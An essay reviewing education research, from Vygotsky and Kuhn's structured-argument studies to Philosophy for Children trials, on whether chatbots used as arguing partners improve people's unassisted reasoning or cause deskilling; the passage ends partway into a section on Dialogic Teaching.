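# Whether AI Dialogue Partners Can Strengthen Human Reasoning Instead of Replacing It

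## What it means to strengthen reasoning rather than replace it

Dialogic argument is reasoning with someone who holds another view and answers back. Socrates taught this way, and education researchers have spent decades studying whether arguing with classmates makes students better at reasoning by themselves. Chatbots that run on large language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) are a new kind of partner. They can argue, question and explain, but they can also give a person the answer.

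Suppose a woman spends six months talking things through with an AI assistant, including whether to change jobs, how to vote on a local housing measure, and what is wrong with her draft of a report. Then she loses access to it, and a colleague brings her a new problem. We could ask whether she reasons better than she did six months ago, or better than she would have after six months of working such things out without the assistant. The first comparison is easier, but it can mislead because people get better at many things just by doing them.

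### The terms

A person's *assisted performance* is how well she does while the AI is available, and her *unassisted performance* is how well she does afterwards, alone. An essay on rent control that a student writes with a chatbot open measures her assisted performance, and the essay she writes by hand in an exam hall a week later measures her unassisted performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people did better with AI help but, after only ten to fifteen minutes of it, did worse alone than people who had received none.

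*Transfer* is the use of a skill on a topic or task the person has not practised. A student who argues about rent control for a month and then writes a better essay on the minimum wage shows near transfer, to a similar task. If she also spots the weak step in a surgeon's case for an operation, she shows far transfer, to a very different task. People who hope that talking to an AI will improve their general judgement are hoping for far transfer, which better essays on similar topics do not guarantee.

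*Scaffolding* is help that lets a learner do a task she could not yet do alone, and that the helper withdraws as she improves. For example, a tutor might supply the first line of a proof one week, a hint the next week and nothing the week after. Supplying the first line every week for a year would not be scaffolding, because the tutor never withdraws the help.

*Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task to a tool. Few people mind offloading memory to a shopping list, but asking a chatbot which of two opposing articles is right offloads judgment, which the reader may have wanted to practise.

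Replacing a person's reasoning can cause two kinds of harm. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, an experienced editor who lets an AI assess manuscripts for two years might find she can no longer say why a chapter drags. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start, as with a trainee editor who has never assessed a manuscript without the AI. Deskilling shows up as a drop from an earlier score, but never-skilling is harder to detect because the trainee has no earlier score and must be compared with people who learned without the tool.

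### Two invented students

Suppose Ana and Ben each score 50 out of 100 on a reasoning test that they take alone. For a term, Ana practises with an answer-giving assistant, a chatbot that supplies solutions on request. Ben practises with a Socratic chatbot, which replies mainly with questions about the user's reasoning. At the end of the term, both take a new, equally difficult test alone.

| Student (invented numbers) | Alone, before | Practice, with AI | Alone, after |
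|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, answer-giving assistant | 50 | 90 | 48 |
| Ben, Socratic chatbot | 50 | 65 | 62 |

A school that looked only at practice work would choose Ana's assistant, because her assisted score is 40 points above her starting level and Ben's is only 15 above his. The order reverses when they take a test alone. Ana's score falls 42 points, from 90 to 48, so her gain came from the assistant. Ben's score falls only 3 points, so he keeps a gain of 12.

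Another invented student, Cleo, also starts at 50, practises for the same number of hours without AI, and scores 60 at the end. Compared with Cleo, Ben scored 2 points higher with the Socratic chatbot, and Ana scored 12 points lower with the answer-giving assistant. Ana's score fell only from 50 to 48, but that small drop hides a term of learning that she missed. If Cleo had scored 65, Ben would still have improved, but by less than if he had never used the chatbot.

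AI dialogue strengthens reasoning only if people who use it later reason better than people who used no AI, and studies have had trouble showing this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) noted that earlier work on Socratic or guarded assistance had prevented losses in later performance but had not yet shown gains over that group. These results are reassuring about skill loss, but they don't support what sellers of AI tutors would like to claim.

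Ana and Ben differ in what they do during practice. *Designing Against Deskilling* makes the same distinction, between interactions that replace a learner's cognitive work and interactions that keep the learner doing it. Two other experiments from 2026 are relevant to this distinction.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that lowering the cost of asking for AI help led people to ask more, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. In a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying ability, skill was more closely related to how much people kept reasoning on their own while they had the AI than to how often they asked it for help. So a person might ask often and lose little skill if she still works through the puzzle herself. The assistant was simulated and the study was short, which limits how far the findings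 apply to months of real use.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports two studies of game-based problem solving, with 139 and 111 participants, that classified conversation turns using a scheme adapted from research on human tutoring. Participants who put their thinking into words later did better on their own, while those who asked outright for solutions did worse. Participants also tended to do better alone when the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse when it had simply supplied the next move. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect prior skill, since a player who already understands the game has more thinking to voice and less need to ask for the move.

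### Why arguing with someone might build reasoning

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the classic explanation of how answering another person's questions could make someone better at thinking alone. In *Genesis of Higher Mental Functions* (1931), he proposed as a general law that every function in a child's cultural development appears twice, first between people and then within the child. Reflection, in his account, is argument that children first have with others and later with themselves. Psychologists had assumed the reverse, that children could already reflect and argued when their reflections collided. Vygotsky credited part of his account to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had described reflection as internal argument.

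A girl might tell her brother that school should start later. He says that football practice would then end in the dark, and she has to find a reply. After many such exchanges, she begins to expect the objection before he makes it, and later she raises it herself when she is alone. She then both makes the claim and challenges it, work she and her brother used to share.

*Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions* (Vygotsky, 1978), a chapter in a posthumous English collection, gives the fullest illustration, which is about pointing. A baby reaches for an object and misses. The mother sees the outstretched hand, takes it as a request and brings the object. The child only later adopts her interpretation and makes the movement deliberately, as a gesture aimed at another person.

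In that chapter, Vygotsky wrote that internalization took "a long series of developmental events", so a few weeks of practice with a chatbot may be far too little. He also wrote that for many functions the external stage "lasts forever", so a person could reason well with a partner for life and never learn to do it alone. The pointing example depends on the child reaching. If the mother fetched every toy before the child reached for it, neither of them would have a movement to interpret. Vygotsky conceded that he knew only the barest outline of the process, and he was writing about children, so applying the idea to adults with settled habits is a further extrapolation.

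Gerald Graff, an American professor of English, reached a similar view from marking essays. He argued that school writing isn't addressed to anyone. In *Entering the Conversation*, the introduction to their textbook *They Say / I Say*, Graff and Birkenstein grant that the standard five-paragraph essay teaches students to state a thesis and support it with evidence. But they say it leaves out the reason people argue, which is that someone else has said something. Their example is the television series *The Sopranos*. A listener told only that its characters are very complex will understand the claim but wonder why you made it, unless you first mention that some people call the characters caricatures of Italian Americans.

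Education researchers, borrowing from Graff, call this absent person the *missing interlocutor*. Graff's remedy was to have students write one in. Electronic Book Review's *Reading the Conflicting Reviews* quotes his 2003 book *Clueless in Academe*, which reports that asking students to include a "naysayer", and giving them sentence templates for it, let them make argumentative moves they had never made before. Graff knew this was only a teacher's testimony. He told Warner, in an interview also titled *Clueless in Academe*, that he would like to teach five sections of first-year composition with the templates and compare them with five without, and complained that one never hears of anybody trying such experiments.

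A student who invents a naysayer, though, picks the objections herself and is likely to pick ones she can answer.

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments in communication. The traditional view is that reasoning exists to improve the individual's own beliefs and decisions, but it does that surprisingly badly. People fail simple logic problems, and when they reflect on a conclusion they reached by intuition, they tend to justify it when they should correct it.

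Mercier and Sperber argue that humans depend heavily on what others tell them, and others sometimes mislead. Listeners therefore protect themselves by judging how far to trust a speaker and by checking whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker who isn't trusted enough can start from premises the listener accepts and show that rejecting the conclusion would be incoherent. This lets the speaker get the message across and lets the listener inspect it before believing it. Mercier and Sperber do not deny that reasoning has other uses, but they think it is better suited to argument, just as feet can run but are better suited to walking.

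On this account, an advocate needs *myside bias*, the tendency to find and favour reasons for the view one already holds, though it would be a serious defect in someone seeking the truth alone. Mercier and Sperber add that people who do poorly on standard reasoning problems argue skilfully when the same problems come up in a real argument.

The serious objection to Mercier and Sperber's theory is that it gives untrained people too much credit. Harrell (2011), in *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments*, pointed to many studies in which people without specific training were generally poor at all three. If she is right, arguing with an opponent will not bring out an ability that was never there. Mercier and Sperber can reply that many tests of reasoning lack a genuine disagreement, so low scores are what their theory predicts. That reply is weaker against evidence that training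 helps even when people work alone. Along these lines, the developmental psychologist Deanna Kuhn (2011), in *What people may do versus can do*, objected that the theory covers how people argue under ordinary conditions but not how well they can learn to argue under supportive ones. She wrote that sustained practice in dialogic argument gives young people more than the temporary benefit of having an opponent present.

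If, as Kuhn objects, an opponent brings out good reasoning only while present, an AI opponent would improve people's reasoning only while they were using it. Strengthening reasoning requires some of the benefit to last after the dialogue ends. In Kuhn's own middle-school programme, some of it lasted. Kuhn and Crowell (2011), in *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking*, found that students who had practised in dialogue wrote better individual essays on new topics.

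### A chatbot in the empty chair

The first argument for using a chatbot as the missing conversation partner is its availability. A classmate has to be awake, interested and willing to disagree. If Vygotsky was right that people need long practice to turn conversation with others into their own reasoning, then a partner that is available at eleven at night, for the fortieth conversation on the same subject, has some value.

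A chatbot can also take any side. In a class where all 25 students want to scrap school uniforms, nobody can practise against a classmate who sincerely defends them. An arguing partner, meaning a chatbot that defends the opposing side, can argue for uniforms one day and against them the next. It can raise objections the student would not have thought of, which addresses the weakness of Graff's naysayer, whose objections the student has to invent. The chatbot's lack of convictions does not obviously matter, because Graff and Birkenstein allow the "they" in an argument to be something a group might say or a view the writer half believes.

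Unlike a classmate, a chatbot can write a student's whole essay in ten seconds. Say a student argues for banning phones in school, and the chatbot objects that parents need to reach their children in an emergency. Kuhn or Graff would want this kind of exchange. But then the student types "how would I answer that?" and the chatbot writes a good rebuttal. The student has supplied only the original claim. Vygotsky expected learners to internalize both sides of an argument like this, and she has not yet done so.

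Trust in the chatbot makes this worse. In Mercier and Sperber's account, arguments serve to persuade listeners who would not accept a statement on the speaker's word alone. A user who assumes the chatbot is probably right has little reason to weigh its arguments, however good they are.

Designers can try to limit how much help the AI gives. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests interfaces that ask for a first attempt, delay assistance, offer partial hints or prompt the user to reflect. Students using these interfaces would have to accept less help than they could easily get from another AI tool.

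## Three years of structured argument in a middle school

Much of the evidence that arguing with others improves how a person reasons alone comes from one urban public middle school in the north-eastern United States. For three years, Kuhn and Crowell, who worked at Teachers College, Columbia University, studied a philosophy class at this school in which students argued with their classmates by text chat.

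The students were 11 or 12 when they started. Four in five were Hispanic or African American, and three in five qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. The school divided its new students into three classes with similar mixes of gender, ethnicity and test scores. Kuhn and Crowell randomly picked two classes to argue and kept the third for comparison. They followed 48 students in the arguing classes and 23 in the comparison class.

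The comparison class also had philosophy twice a week, with a teacher from the school. It covered more topics than the arguing classes did, including some of the same ones, mostly through whole-class discussions that the teacher led. Its students wrote 14 essays a year, and the arguing students wrote 4. If students get better at essays by writing them, the comparison class should have come out ahead.

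### One topic in thirteen sessions

The arguing classes spent a quarter of the school year on each question. One first-year question was whether parents should be allowed to teach a child at home, and one second-year question was about China's one-child policy. Students chose their own sides. The researchers had tested the topics beforehand to find ones that would split a class about evenly.

For the first three sessions, students worked in groups of seven or eight who agreed with one another. An adult coach kept each group going but did not supply arguments. The students wrote their reasons on cards and ranked the cards by strength. Then they guessed how the other side would reply and prepared answers. For example, a group that favours home-schooling might have a card saying that parents know their child best. It might expect the reply that few parents can teach chemistry, and answer that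 parents can hire a tutor. Students stapled the expected reply and their answer, which they called a "comeback", to the original card.

The researchers introduced evidence gradually. Towards the end of the first year, they began handing out envelopes with a question on the outside and a short answer inside. One question, for a topic on animal rights, was whether animal testing had led to cures for human diseases. Students showed little interest at first. In the second year they could submit their own questions, and the coaches brought answers to the next session. By the end of that year the students were writing all the questions, and in the third year they came up with 50 on one topic.

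The chats took up the next six sessions. Two students on the same side shared a screen and argued for about 25 minutes against a pair from the other side, with a new opposing pair each time. The partners had to agree on what to type. While they waited for a reply, they filled in a sheet about one of their own arguments one day and one of their opponents' the next. They wrote down what the counterargument had been and whether they could improve on it. This is much easier with a written chat than with speech because students can reread what was said.

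Students then prepared for two sessions and held a spoken debate. One student at a time took a "hot seat" against someone from the other side for three minutes, while teammates passed notes or called a one-minute huddle. In the last session, the class went through a diagram of the debate, with points added for good counterarguments and deducted for unwarranted assumptions. Each student then wrote an essay alone.

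Four such cycles took about 43 hours of lessons a year, and students spent only about 10 of those hours chatting with opponents. The topics seem to have held the students' attention. Kuhn and Crowell were startled by how many students at first saw nothing wrong with selling human organs, and by how many wanted medical research done on prisoners instead of animals because prisoners are guilty and animals are innocent.

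### What the students wrote alone

At the start of the programme and at the end of each year, students in all three classes wrote an essay on whether a new school should pay all its teachers the same or pay more to those with more experience. None of the classes had studied this question. Because students might improve just by answering the same question four times, they also wrote an essay at the end of the third year on a new question, whether doctors and family members should be allowed to help people with an incurable illness end their lives.

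Coders split each essay into single ideas and sorted them, without knowing which class the essay came from or when the student wrote it. Most students who argue in writing give only reasons for their own position. A *dual-perspective argument* criticises the opposing position, so the writer has to think through a view other than her own. For example, one student who wanted teachers' pay to rise with experience wrote that equal pay would leave experienced teachers "fed up", and that they would quit.

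An *integrative argument* admits a weakness in the writer's own position or a strength in the other. Another student on the same side conceded that it seems unfair to base salary on age, but called it "a clever way to keep good teachers for a longer time". Unlike a dual-perspective argument, in which the reasons all still support the writer's conclusion, an integrative argument includes reasons that point in different directions, and the writer has to weigh them.

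| Students whose teacher-pay essay had at least one | Start | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-perspective argument, arguing classes | 35% | 67% | 79% | 79% |
| Dual-perspective argument, comparison class | 35% | 38% | 19% | 29% |
| Integrative argument, arguing classes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Integrative argument, comparison class | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

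After three years and about 42 essays, students in the comparison class were no more likely to criticise the opposing view than at the start. Longer essays alone do not explain why the arguing students did better, since essays grew by similar amounts in all the classes.

The gains were slow. A gap between the groups appeared by the end of the first year, but the average number of dual-perspective arguments per essay did not differ reliably until the end of the second. Integrative arguments on teacher pay took three years to appear.

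On the essay about assisted dying, 73% of the arguing students and 29% of the comparison students made a dual-perspective argument. For integrative arguments, the figures were 30% and 18%, a much smaller gap than the 30% and zero on the teacher pay essay. With 60 students in one group and 28 in the other, the smaller gap could easily be chance. So there is good evidence that the programme taught students to criticise an opposing view, but weaker evidence that it taught them to concede a point and weigh it.

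After each of the final essays, students listed any questions whose answers would help them make their argument. On teacher pay, the arguing students asked 4.2 questions on average and the comparison students asked 0.3. On assisted dying, the averages were 3.3 and 1.6. The arguing students' questions about assisted dying concerned the issue in general, such as what share of people with incurable diseases want to die, while three-quarters of the comparison students' questions were about the imaginary patient, such as how old the person was.

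Kuhn and Crowell take this to mean that the arguing students had come to see evidence as relevant to arguments about social issues, and had not merely learned a routine. But these students had been submitting questions like these to their coaches since the second year, so some of the difference may be classroom habit.

The researchers then repeated the first two years of the programme with the next year's entering students, 37 in the arguing group and 21 in the comparison group. The share of arguing students who made a dual-perspective argument about teacher pay rose from 30% to 54% to 73%, compared with 38% of the comparison group at the end. Five of the arguing students made an integrative argument by then, a year earlier than in the first round. The difference between the groups in the number of questions could have been due to chance. The researchers tested this comparison group only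 once, so its starting level is unknown. They also had to drop some students from the analysis because the school moved them between classes late in the second year over their behaviour.

### How much three classes can prove

The main study's statistics treat its students as independent, but they were grouped in three classrooms. A weak teacher or an unruly group in the comparison class could have produced much of the gap. To partly address this, Kuhn and Crowell gave the assisted-dying question to 50 students of the same age at a closely matched school. Of these, 24% made a dual-perspective argument, close to the 29% in the comparison class, so the comparison class looks ordinary.

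It's harder to rule out that the arguing classes gained from something other than arguing. They had an adult for every seven or eight students during group work, while the comparison class had one teacher for about thirty. They were also doing something new, with researchers who had designed it and hoped it would work. The second round took place in the same school with the same team, so it has the same weaknesses.

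The scoring also favours what the programme drilled, because students spent weeks stapling counterarguments to cards and coders then counted counterarguments. This is a fair test of near transfer, since students had to apply the skills they had practised to a new topic. But nobody checked whether they became better at spotting a bad argument in a newspaper or reached sounder conclusions about teacher pay.

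Shi, Matos and Kuhn (2019), in *Dialog as a bridge to argumentative writing*, ran a year-long version with sixth graders, who then used evidence to weaken claims as well as support them, more than students who had not taken part. Judging by a recall test, better memory for the evidence does not seem to explain such gains.

The programme is hard to copy mainly because it combines so many parts, including opponents, teammates, evidence, coaches and a scored debate. Kuhn and Crowell wrote that further experiments would have to isolate the parts that work. They had made one small attempt themselves in the first year, when one arguing class spent more time preparing and the other spent more time chatting. The two did equally well, but two classes are too few to settle much. Later experiments took up this work and bear directly on what an AI partner would need to supply. Almost all of them come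 from Kuhn, her students or her co-authors, so they are not independent checks on her ideas.

### Whether the opponent has to disagree

If opponents are what make the programme work, students who prepare just as hard without them should gain less. Iordanou and Kuhn (2020), in *Contemplating the Opposition*, tested this with 131 students aged 10 and 11 in a southern European city. One teacher, who did not know the purpose of the study, taught all six classes. The students argued about whether their country should make electricity from natural gas or solar power. They all prepared for the same debate and had seen the same 24 cards of evidence by the end.

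In half the classes, pairs chatted with pairs from the other side and tried to persuade them. In the other half, pairs chatted only with pairs who agreed with them, and together they worked out what their opponents would say and how to reply.

A week after the last session, 94% of the students who had faced opponents wrote an essay with at least one claim backed by evidence, up from 68% at the start. Among students who had talked only to allies, the share stayed at about 62%. The difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who fell short usually copied out evidence without connecting it to a claim. The two groups criticised the other side equally often, but sixteen students who had faced opponents used evidence that counted against their own position, compared with four who had talked to allies.

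The students also wrote about a topic they had not discussed, whether to ban cigarette sales. Those who had faced opponents went from 1.5 evidence-backed claims per essay to 4.4, and those who had talked to allies went from 1.4 to 2.7, a reliable difference. But most of these claims supported the writer's own view. Only 18% of the students who had faced opponents and 5% of those who had talked to allies criticised the other side at all.

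Forty-four of the students continued for a second year with a new topic, genetically modified food. By the end of that year, 53% of those with opponents conceded a weakness in their own position on that topic, compared with 9% of those with allies. On cigarettes, 32% of those with opponents now criticised the opposing view, compared with 5% of those with allies. As in the American school, the harder skills took two years to appear. But each group now had only one class, so differences between classrooms could again explain the result.

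During the first year, observers noted which evidence six pairs in each group chose to read. In the early sessions, four of the six pairs with opponents looked mostly at evidence about the other side's option. None of the pairs with allies did, although they knew a debate was coming. Someone who must answer an objection in a few minutes has a stronger reason to look into it than someone who is only told to expect one.

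This is a point in favour of a chatbot that argues back. A chatbot that helps a user build her own case puts her in the same position as the students who talked to allies, and those students learned less about seeing the weak points in their own view.

Iordanou and Kuhn draw the stronger conclusion that it helps to encounter the opposing view in a person who holds it. They quote the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wrote that we must hear arguments from people "who actually believe them". If Mill was right, a chatbot that defends gas today and solar tomorrow is a poor opponent. But Iordanou and Kuhn's experiment cannot show whether an opponent's sincerity matters, because the students who talked to allies had no opponent. A third group, arguing against classmates told to defend a view they rejected, would have separated the effect of sincerity from the effect of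 having an opponent.

AI can also match students with human opponents instead of arguing with them itself. *ArguAgent* (Kleiman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads each student's written answer to a science question, rates the quality of the argument from 0 to 4, and sorts students by the position they take. It then proposes groups of three who disagree with one another but argue about equally well. In simulations of 100 classes, 95% of the groups met both conditions. The students were simulated, so nobody knows yet whether real students learn more in such groups.

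### A teammate, a co-author and an expert

Most people talk to a chatbot alone, but the American students always had a teammate beside them during the chats, and this seems to have mattered. *Arguing with peers* (Shaenfield, 2010) examined the benefits of two kinds of discourse. Kuhn and Crowell, citing a later manuscript by Shaenfield, report that students did worse when they argued without a same-side partner. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much worse the students did.

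One explanation is that a teammate makes students talk about the argument as well as take part in it. Two students who have to agree on a message will ask each other whether it answers what the other side said. Shaenfield (2009), in *The role of meta-level regulation in developing argumentive discourse skills*, studied whether this kind of attention to goals and strategy was associated with improvement among 26 eighth graders. Kuhn, Goh and colleagues (2008), in *Arguing on the Computer*, had already paired students and given them transcripts to reflect on to encourage such attention.

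A school could keep this feature by seating two students in front of one chatbot, which would also need half as many screens.

In *The Effects of Collaboration on Student Writing Development* (Boyd, 2018), two low-performing seventh-grade classes, 54 students in all, followed the argument curriculum for a year. Towards the end of each topic, students in one class wrote a joint essay with a classmate who held the opposite view, while students in the other wrote an extra essay alone. In the final essays, which everyone wrote alone, the students who had written jointly anticipated the other side's arguments better and made more integrative arguments. They often reused points their partner had contributed, especially ones that went against their own position.

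Boyd's result is suggestive at best because each group had only one class. A chatbot could easily play the co-author who disagrees, as long as the student does her share of the writing.

A chatbot also argues much more fluently than a twelve-year-old, which raises the question of whether students learn from a much stronger opponent. Papathomas and Kuhn (2017), in *Learning to argue via apprenticeship*, had educated adults secretly replace the opposing students in half the chats. The adults concentrated on the strongest moves, which attack the opponent's argument directly. Students who had faced them improved more than students who argued only with peers, and the gap widened from topic to topic. The gap remained at the end, when each student argued alone about something new.

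Halpern (2022), in *Youth Apprenticeship in Reasoned Discourse*, studied structured argument in a form closer to a conversation with a chatbot. Sixty-four adolescents argued one to one, by anonymous text chat, in 20 daily sessions over four weeks. Some of them argued with a skilled adult instead of another student in half their conversations. All the students improved, but those who had argued with the adult improved faster, and the strongest kind of counterargument made up a larger share of what they wrote in the chats. Halpern cites *Developing Argumentation Strategies in Electronic Dialogs*, an experiment with 54 adolescents by Mayweg-Paus, Macagno and Kuhn, as one of the few other studies to find that a more capable opponent helps, given time.

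Most of the gains Halpern's students made in chat did not carry over to their essays. Only the habit of criticising the other side did so reliably. The other gains may take longer than four weeks to carry over, given that Kuhn and Crowell's students needed two or three years. We should also expect this result if people argue better with an opponent present than alone.

Students would see little difference if a language model replaced the adult in Halpern's study. But Halpern's students thought they were arguing with someone their own age, whom they could hope to beat and had no special reason to trust. Students who were told that their opponent was an AI might give in too soon or not care about winning. All the students also spent at least half their time arguing with each other, so we can't learn from these experiments what happens to someone who argues only with an expert.

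### Arguments with nobody on the other side

A person might not need a partner if she can write both parts herself. Zavala and Kuhn (2017), in *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, gave 60 undergraduates a list of a troubled city's problems and two mayoral candidates' promises. Half wrote a script in which two television commentators argue about which candidate is better. The other half wrote an essay on the candidates' merits. Everyone then wrote a two-minute speech for the candidate they preferred.

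Students who had written a dialogue mentioned more of the city's problems in their speeches than those who had written an essay, an average of 2.1 against 1.2. Twenty per cent of the dialogue writers made an unsupported claim, compared with 60% of the essay writers, one of whom praised a candidate as "reliable, trustworthy, organized" without naming any policy. The students also read two historians' conflicting accounts of an invented war. Eight of the 30 essay writers, and none of the dialogue writers, treated the disagreement as a matter of fact, to be settled by finding out which account was right or by adding the two together. But nobody had tested the students beforehand, and the session took less than an hour, so these differences may only be a passing effect of having just written two opposing voices.

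The result for the speeches is also less secure than it looks. Zavala's 2016 dissertation, *How Construction of a Dialog Influences Argumentive Writing and Epistemological Understanding*, had already analysed the same 60 students' work, sorting their statements differently. She found that the benefit of the dialogue largely disappeared in the speeches, where both groups mostly praised their own candidate. In the 2017 article, the dialogue writers' odds of criticising or comparing candidates were thirty or forty times higher. But those odds are relative to unsupported claims, which the dialogue writers hardly ever made, and this inflates the ratios. The safest reading is that writing a dialogue made students back up what they said, but may not have made them more willing to deal with the other side.

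Zavala and Kuhn call an imagined partner a "less desirable but still productive substitute" for a real one. It is also free, so a trial of an arguing chatbot ought to include people who spend the same amount of time writing both sides of the argument themselves, to test whether the chatbot's users do any better.

In *Constructed dialogs reveal skill development in argumentive writing*, Shi (2020) tested 54 Chinese students aged 11 and 12 by having them write an invented dialogue after a four-month argument course. They did better than others their age, matched students two years older at counterargument, and outperformed them at using evidence. Shi suggests that the myside bias in students' essays may come partly from not understanding what an essay is for, rather than from an inability to see the other side. If so, a study that tests chatbot users only with essays could miss something they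 have learned. However, writing a dialogue prompts students to consider an opposing view, which they would have to do unprompted at work or in a voting booth.

People can also watch others argue. In *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse*, Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024) recruited 70 adults in parks and outside coffee shops and showed them a video of two actors who disagreed about illegal immigration. Half saw the actors argue with each other, and half saw each actor make the same points separately. All the participants then explained what they thought should happen to young people brought to the United States illegally as children.

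Of those who saw the argument, 46% discussed both letting the young people stay and sending them back, compared with 29% of those who saw the separate statements and 25% of those who saw no video. Those who saw the argument also said more and were more likely to connect opposing reasons with "but" or "however" (20% against 6%). The researchers interviewed only people who wanted to let the young people stay, because nearly everyone they met held that view. They did the interviews right after the video, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would last a week.

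A chatbot could easily stage such an argument between two characters. The viewer may find it easier to listen because she would not have to defend herself. But she would not practise answering anyone, and practice took up most of the time in the middle-school programme.

The same experiment has a less welcome finding for designers of Socratic chatbots. Before explaining their view, some people who saw no video answered five yes-or-no questions about how far it went, such as whether the parents, grandparents, and aunts and uncles should be allowed to stay too. Only 4% of these people then discussed both options, against 25% of those who explained their view first. Kuhn and colleagues call this a slight tendency, and there were only about 30 people in each group. A good Socratic questioner would also ask more open questions. But the popular idea that people think more deeply when asked about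 their own opinion has little experimental support, and here the questions seem to have made their reasoning simpler.

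## School trials of talk-based teaching on a larger scale

Kuhn and Crowell tested their own lessons in one school, with extra adults in the room. Most teachers work alone with about thirty pupils and have to prepare them for national tests. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials of teaching methods and hires outside evaluators to judge them, has tested talk-based teaching under those conditions. Two of its trials were of the Philosophy for Children programme and one was of Dialogic Teaching.

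The evaluators report *effect sizes*. An effect size is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores spread. An effect size of 0.1 would move a pupil from the middle of the range past about four in every hundred of the others. The Foundation also converts effect sizes into months of extra progress, but the conversion is coarse. In these trials, 0.09 counted as one month and 0.10 as two.

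### Philosophy for Children in 48 schools

Matthew Lipman developed Philosophy for Children in New Jersey in 1970. In the English version, pupils sit in a circle and the teacher shows them a story, picture or short film that raises an idea such as fairness or truth. After a minute's silent thought, small groups write questions and the class votes for one to discuss. Anyone who agrees or disagrees with a classmate has to give a reason. The teacher asks for evidence and counterexamples, and tries to show by example that people can drop an opinion after hearing a good argument against it. At the end, each pupil gives a last thought, which nobody may contradict.

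In *Philosophy for Children*, Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2015) evaluated a trial that ran through 2013 in 48 schools with many poor pupils. They picked 22 schools at random to start at once, and the other 26 waited. The trial covered 3,159 pupils aged 8 to 10. SAPERE, the society that promotes the method in Britain, trained teachers for two days, and its trainers then visited to demonstrate lessons and give feedback. Most schools held one session a week, usually in place of a literacy lesson.

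The main outcome was the progress that the 1,529 pupils in the older year group made between the national assessments at ages 7 and 11. The effect sizes were 0.12 in reading, 0.10 in maths and 0.03 in writing. For low-income pupils who qualified for free school meals, they were 0.29, 0.20 and 0.17.

Both year groups also took the Cognitive Abilities Test, an online test of verbal, numerical, spatial and other reasoning. The effect on it was 0.07, and the poorer pupils, who had gained most on the national tests, gained nothing. Gorard and colleagues could not explain the difference. They rated the evidence as moderately secure, concluded that the programme had added about two months' progress in reading and maths, and saw only "some promise" in the reasoning scores. In a later journal article, *Can ‘Philosophy for Children’ Improve Primary School Attainment?* (2017), they were more cautious,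 calling an emphasis on reasoning promising for schools that want better results soon, but perhaps not the most effective choice.

Billy Camden reported in the newspaper *Schools Week* that critics objected to the report's lack of a statistical significance test, and that the Foundation defended its methods. The starting scores are a bigger worry. By chance, the comparison schools began 0.16 ahead in reading. They finished 0.04 ahead, and the evaluators credited the whole narrowing to philosophy lessons. But a lead that comes partly from chance tends to shrink whatever the schools teach. The report's figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between reading scores at 7 and at 11, so a lead of 0.16 should have shrunk to about 0.10 without the programme. That leaves an effect of roughly 0.06, half the published figure. The same calculation for maths leaves 0.04. This correction is rough because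 it ignores differences between schools, but it makes the later result much less surprising.

### Philosophy for Children in 198 schools

The Foundation then paid for a trial about four times as large. *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) compared 75 schools that took up the programme with 123 that did not. *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021), a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, gives the number of students as 3,601. That is only about 18 per school, so it probably counts just the pupils eligible for free school meals, whose reading scores at age 11 were the main outcome.

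In the Education Endowment Foundation's *Philosophy for Children effectiveness trial*, schools were meant to begin with weekly sessions and gradually work the approach into other subjects, with a SAPERE trainer supporting a lead teacher. Pupils on free school meals made no additional progress in reading, and the evaluators found no effect on reading or maths for the whole year group. The Foundation gave this result its highest security rating, five out of five, and has no plans for another trial.

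Of the teachers in the programme, 96% felt that their pupils had come to respect other people's opinions more, and 93% felt that pupils expressed their views more clearly. The pupils' own answers to two survey statements, including "I am good at explaining my ideas to other people", showed no such improvement. The Foundation concedes that two statements are a crude measure, but teachers who have spent two years on a programme are not neutral judges of it either. Anyone evaluating an AI tutor by asking its users should expect the same problem.

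Both trials can be sound. On its page about the 48-school trial, the Foundation now calls it an efficacy trial, which tests whether a method can work under the best possible conditions, although the evaluators originally described it as an effectiveness trial. An effectiveness trial, such as the one in 198 schools, tests a method under everyday conditions. Two years into that trial, 35 of the 75 schools were not running the programme at the expected level, and six of those had never run it, because of other priorities or a change of head. If the lessons raised reading by 0.12 where teachers gave them fully and had no effect elsewhere, the average across all 75 schools would be about 0.06, too little to count as even two months of progress.

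Chance also affects the results of small trials more. The planners of the 48-school trial assumed an effect of 0.4, because earlier studies had found effects of about that size. By their rule of thumb, the number of pupils needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the effect, which gives 100 pupils for an effect of 0.4 and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. Trials that assign whole schools need many more, because pupils in the same school resemble one another.

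The earlier studies were small, and some used a reasoning test written for Lipman's own institute to measure what his lessons taught. One review, which Gorard and colleagues cite, put their average effect at 0.43. The study with the most impressive result, in Dundee, reported an effect of 0.7 on the Cognitive Abilities Test after 16 months of weekly lessons, but it had complete data for only 115 of its 177 pupils. As the trials grew, the effect fell from around 0.4 to 0.1 and then to nothing detectable. Reports of large gains from AI tutors in a few classrooms deserve suspicion for the same reason.

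### Dialogic Teaching

In many classrooms the teacher asks a question with one right answer, a child answers, and the teacher says whether the answer is correct. The education researcher Robin Alexander developed Dialogic Teaching to change this pattern by having each answer lead to another question. Pupils learn ground rules for talk, and teachers practise ways of probing and building on what pupils say in English, maths and science.

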